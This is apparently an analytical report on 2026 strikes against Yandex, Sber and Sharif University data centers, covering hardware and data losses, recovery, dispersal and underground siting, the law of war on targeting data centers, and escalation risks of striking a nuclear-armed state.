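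On 14 October drones attacked the city of Balakovo, where Sber was building a data center. The attack killed one person and damaged several residential buildings. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that photographs also suggest damage to the data center building. Sber's first deputy chief executive confirmed the hit, according to News.gr's *Ουκρανικά drones έπληξαν το μεγαλύτερο κέντρο δεδομένων της Ρωσίας* (2026). Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also names a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte as a target.

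Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, acknowledged the campaign and called it retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." Antoniuk reported that Russian strikes in late September had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and that one attack had cut off about 100,000 households around Kyiv. Moscow claimed those data centers supported Ukraine's armed forces.

The three Yandex data centers that were hit have a combined capacity of about 115 MW, or about 4% of the 2.6 GW that Russia's data centers of all kinds reportedly used in 2024. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) says the sites hit in October accounted for roughly 11% of the country's data center capacity, citing *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026). Benson's article appeared two days before the attack on Sber, so the 11% can cover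 only the Yandex sites. That share would put Russia's total capacity at only about 1 GW, so it probably refers to a narrower group, such as commercial data centers.

### What happened to the accelerators

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in the Sasovo data center, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. The two in Sasovo contain 2,688 of the three machines' 3,776 A100s. A week after the first strike, specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant that all three had probably suffered serious damage. They reasoned that the cooling systems draw in outside air, which could have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning the machines could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), a reprint of the T-invariant article.

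Yandex contradicted this on 26 October, saying that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three machines work independently and can be in different places.

Most of the A100s in Yandex's supercomputers probably survived. Yandex knows more about its machines than outside specialists do, and it would have little reason to set them up elsewhere if soot had ruined them. But it also wanted to reassure customers and investors, it had earlier declined to answer the same question from Reuters, and nobody independent has inspected the hardware. Yandex's assurance does not cover any accelerators in its ordinary cloud servers, and the strikes destroyed some of those servers.

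Even if Ukraine had destroyed all three supercomputers, Russia would have lost only 6–13% of the accelerators that public evidence can account for. The machines' 1.2 MW is about 1% of the three sites' capacity. The Sber site was unfinished, so it may not have contained any chips. Many more of Russia's accelerators are in the 1,111 servers that came through India, and the locations of those servers are not publicly known.

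### Service, data and hardware

The table separates the kinds of loss.

| | Sharif | Yandex | Sber, Balakovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | All web services down | Weeks of disruption, most services restored by 11 November | None known, since the site was unfinished |
| Data | Decades of research data, according to the university | 2.84% of cloud customers' data | None known |
| Hardware | Servers destroyed, number unknown | Some equipment destroyed, supercomputers intact according to Yandex | Building damaged |
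| Repair | Unknown | Up to six months | Unknown |

Yandex restored services faster than it could repair buildings because it could run them elsewhere. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company moved work to its other data centers after the first strike. It also had reserve sites ready, and the digital ministry helped it find more, according to *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (ServerNews, 2026). This approach became harder to sustain once three of the company's six data centers were damaged. Yandex then advised cloud customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own network, and arranged for three competitors to help take on those customers.

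Yandex said that customers who used its backup tools lost no data. The missing 2.84% of Yandex Cloud customer data belonged to customers who had no backups on the platform and whose data had been on badly damaged equipment. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, using the company's figures for 2025. Yandex did not disclose the volume, the number of customers affected or its method of calculation, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026).

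Hardware takes longest to replace. Experts gave the newspaper Kommersant the six-month estimate by 12 October, when the full damage was still unclear. Experts cited by Euronews later that month thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

Sharif's Persian models may have survived in the same way. If each had 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, it would take up 60 GB, and a researcher could have kept a copy on a thumb drive. Keeping backups in different cities protects them better against drones than against hackers, who may be able to erase several copies through one central system.

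Spare accelerators would be harder to find than the servers that Yandex moved email and payments to. A Russian operator who lost 180 H100 servers running a thousand agents would probably have to take 180 more from another user.

### Dispersal, air defense and mines

A Russian government decree would make such a transfer easier. It requires owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity to help keep the country's IT infrastructure running, according to Stan (2026), in *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească*. The requirement is not specific to accelerators, but if it included them, officials could use the reserved machines for the systems they considered most important.

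Yandex has also opened cloud zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, and it now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines. Secrecy should help, because the targets so far were easy to identify. Yandex had announced in 2021 that two of its supercomputers were in Sasovo.

An operator who only runs models could also spread the machines out. The 180 servers in the example could go into ten rooms of 18 servers each. Each room would draw about 180 kW before cooling, which is small enough to hide in an ordinary building. The agents would work almost as well, and an attacker who found and destroyed one room would stop a tenth of the agents.

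The digital and defense ministries have discussed how to protect data centers but have not published a plan. After the attacks, Putin called an emergency meeting at the Kremlin on information security, according to Vedomosti's *Какой ущерб Сбербанку могли принести атаки беспилотников на дата-центр* (2026). Air-defense crews and missiles are limited, and a battery placed beside a data center cannot guard a refinery or an air base.

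A Siberian mine would put servers under rock and much farther from Ukraine. Drones could still hit the substation and cooling equipment on the surface, but Russia can replace those more easily than Nvidia chips. The work would be expensive, and remote sites would need new power and fiber lines. The United Arab Emirates is also considering underground construction. After Iranian attacks, it will probably replace a planned 26-square-kilometer AI campus with a network of smaller sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

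### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war protects civilian property, including most data centers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, allows an attack on an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must also call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with that advantage. Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds every country.

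The dispute over Sharif is mainly about facts. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) noted that the US, the EU and Britain had sanctioned the university for allegedly cooperating with Iranian military and nuclear bodies, and that intentional attacks on educational institutions could be a war crime. Sanctions on the whole university do not show that this building helped the military. If the center ran weapons simulations, the attackers would have a much stronger case, but they have published no evidence that it did. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, warns that research with both civilian and military uses puts universities in danger.

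Zelensky's explanation alone would not justify the attacks on Yandex, because the treaty forbids reprisals against civilian property. Ukraine would have to argue that the sites helped Russia fight, and it could support that argument by showing that they had military customers or helped develop weapons. The machine-tool plant at Sasovo might have been a lawful target in its own right if it supplied the arms industry. Russia would have difficulty objecting to such arguments in principle, because it justified its own strikes on Ukrainian data centers by alleging that they had military uses.

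The 10% decree may weaken the protection of other Russian data centers. A data center that reserves capacity for the state is not automatically a military target, but it could become one if the armed forces use that capacity. Mixed use also makes it harder to judge whether a strike is proportionate. Under the treaty, attackers must weigh civilian deaths, injuries and property damage, so canceled taxi rides would count for little, but the failure of a hospital system during an emergency could count heavily.

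An AI system that was attacking another country's forces, or planning such attacks, would probably meet the treaty's first condition. The second would be harder to meet if the operator could restart the model elsewhere within hours, because a strike would then bring little military advantage.

### Striking a nuclear-armed host

Ukraine has bombed data centers in Russia without provoking a nuclear response, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if the United States did the same. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, and Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, power stations and data centers, so Ukraine's strikes on data centers added little to the risk of escalation. An American strike on a data center in peacetime would start a conflict between two nuclear powers, and Russian commanders might mistake it for the beginning of a larger attack.

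North Korea is also outside any war comparable to these two, and outsiders know of no large AI site there. Attacking a suspected server room would risk nuclear war.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the Sharif strike was a minor event in a war that had already killed more than 2,000 people. Even so, the Revolutionary Guards responded to the attacks on universities by declaring American- and Israeli-affiliated universities "legitimate targets", Al Jazeera reported. A country that bombs data centers may also have its own attacked. The United States has far more to lose from such an exchange than Iran or Russia, because one American campus, New Carlisle, has about nine times the capacity of the three Yandex sites combined.
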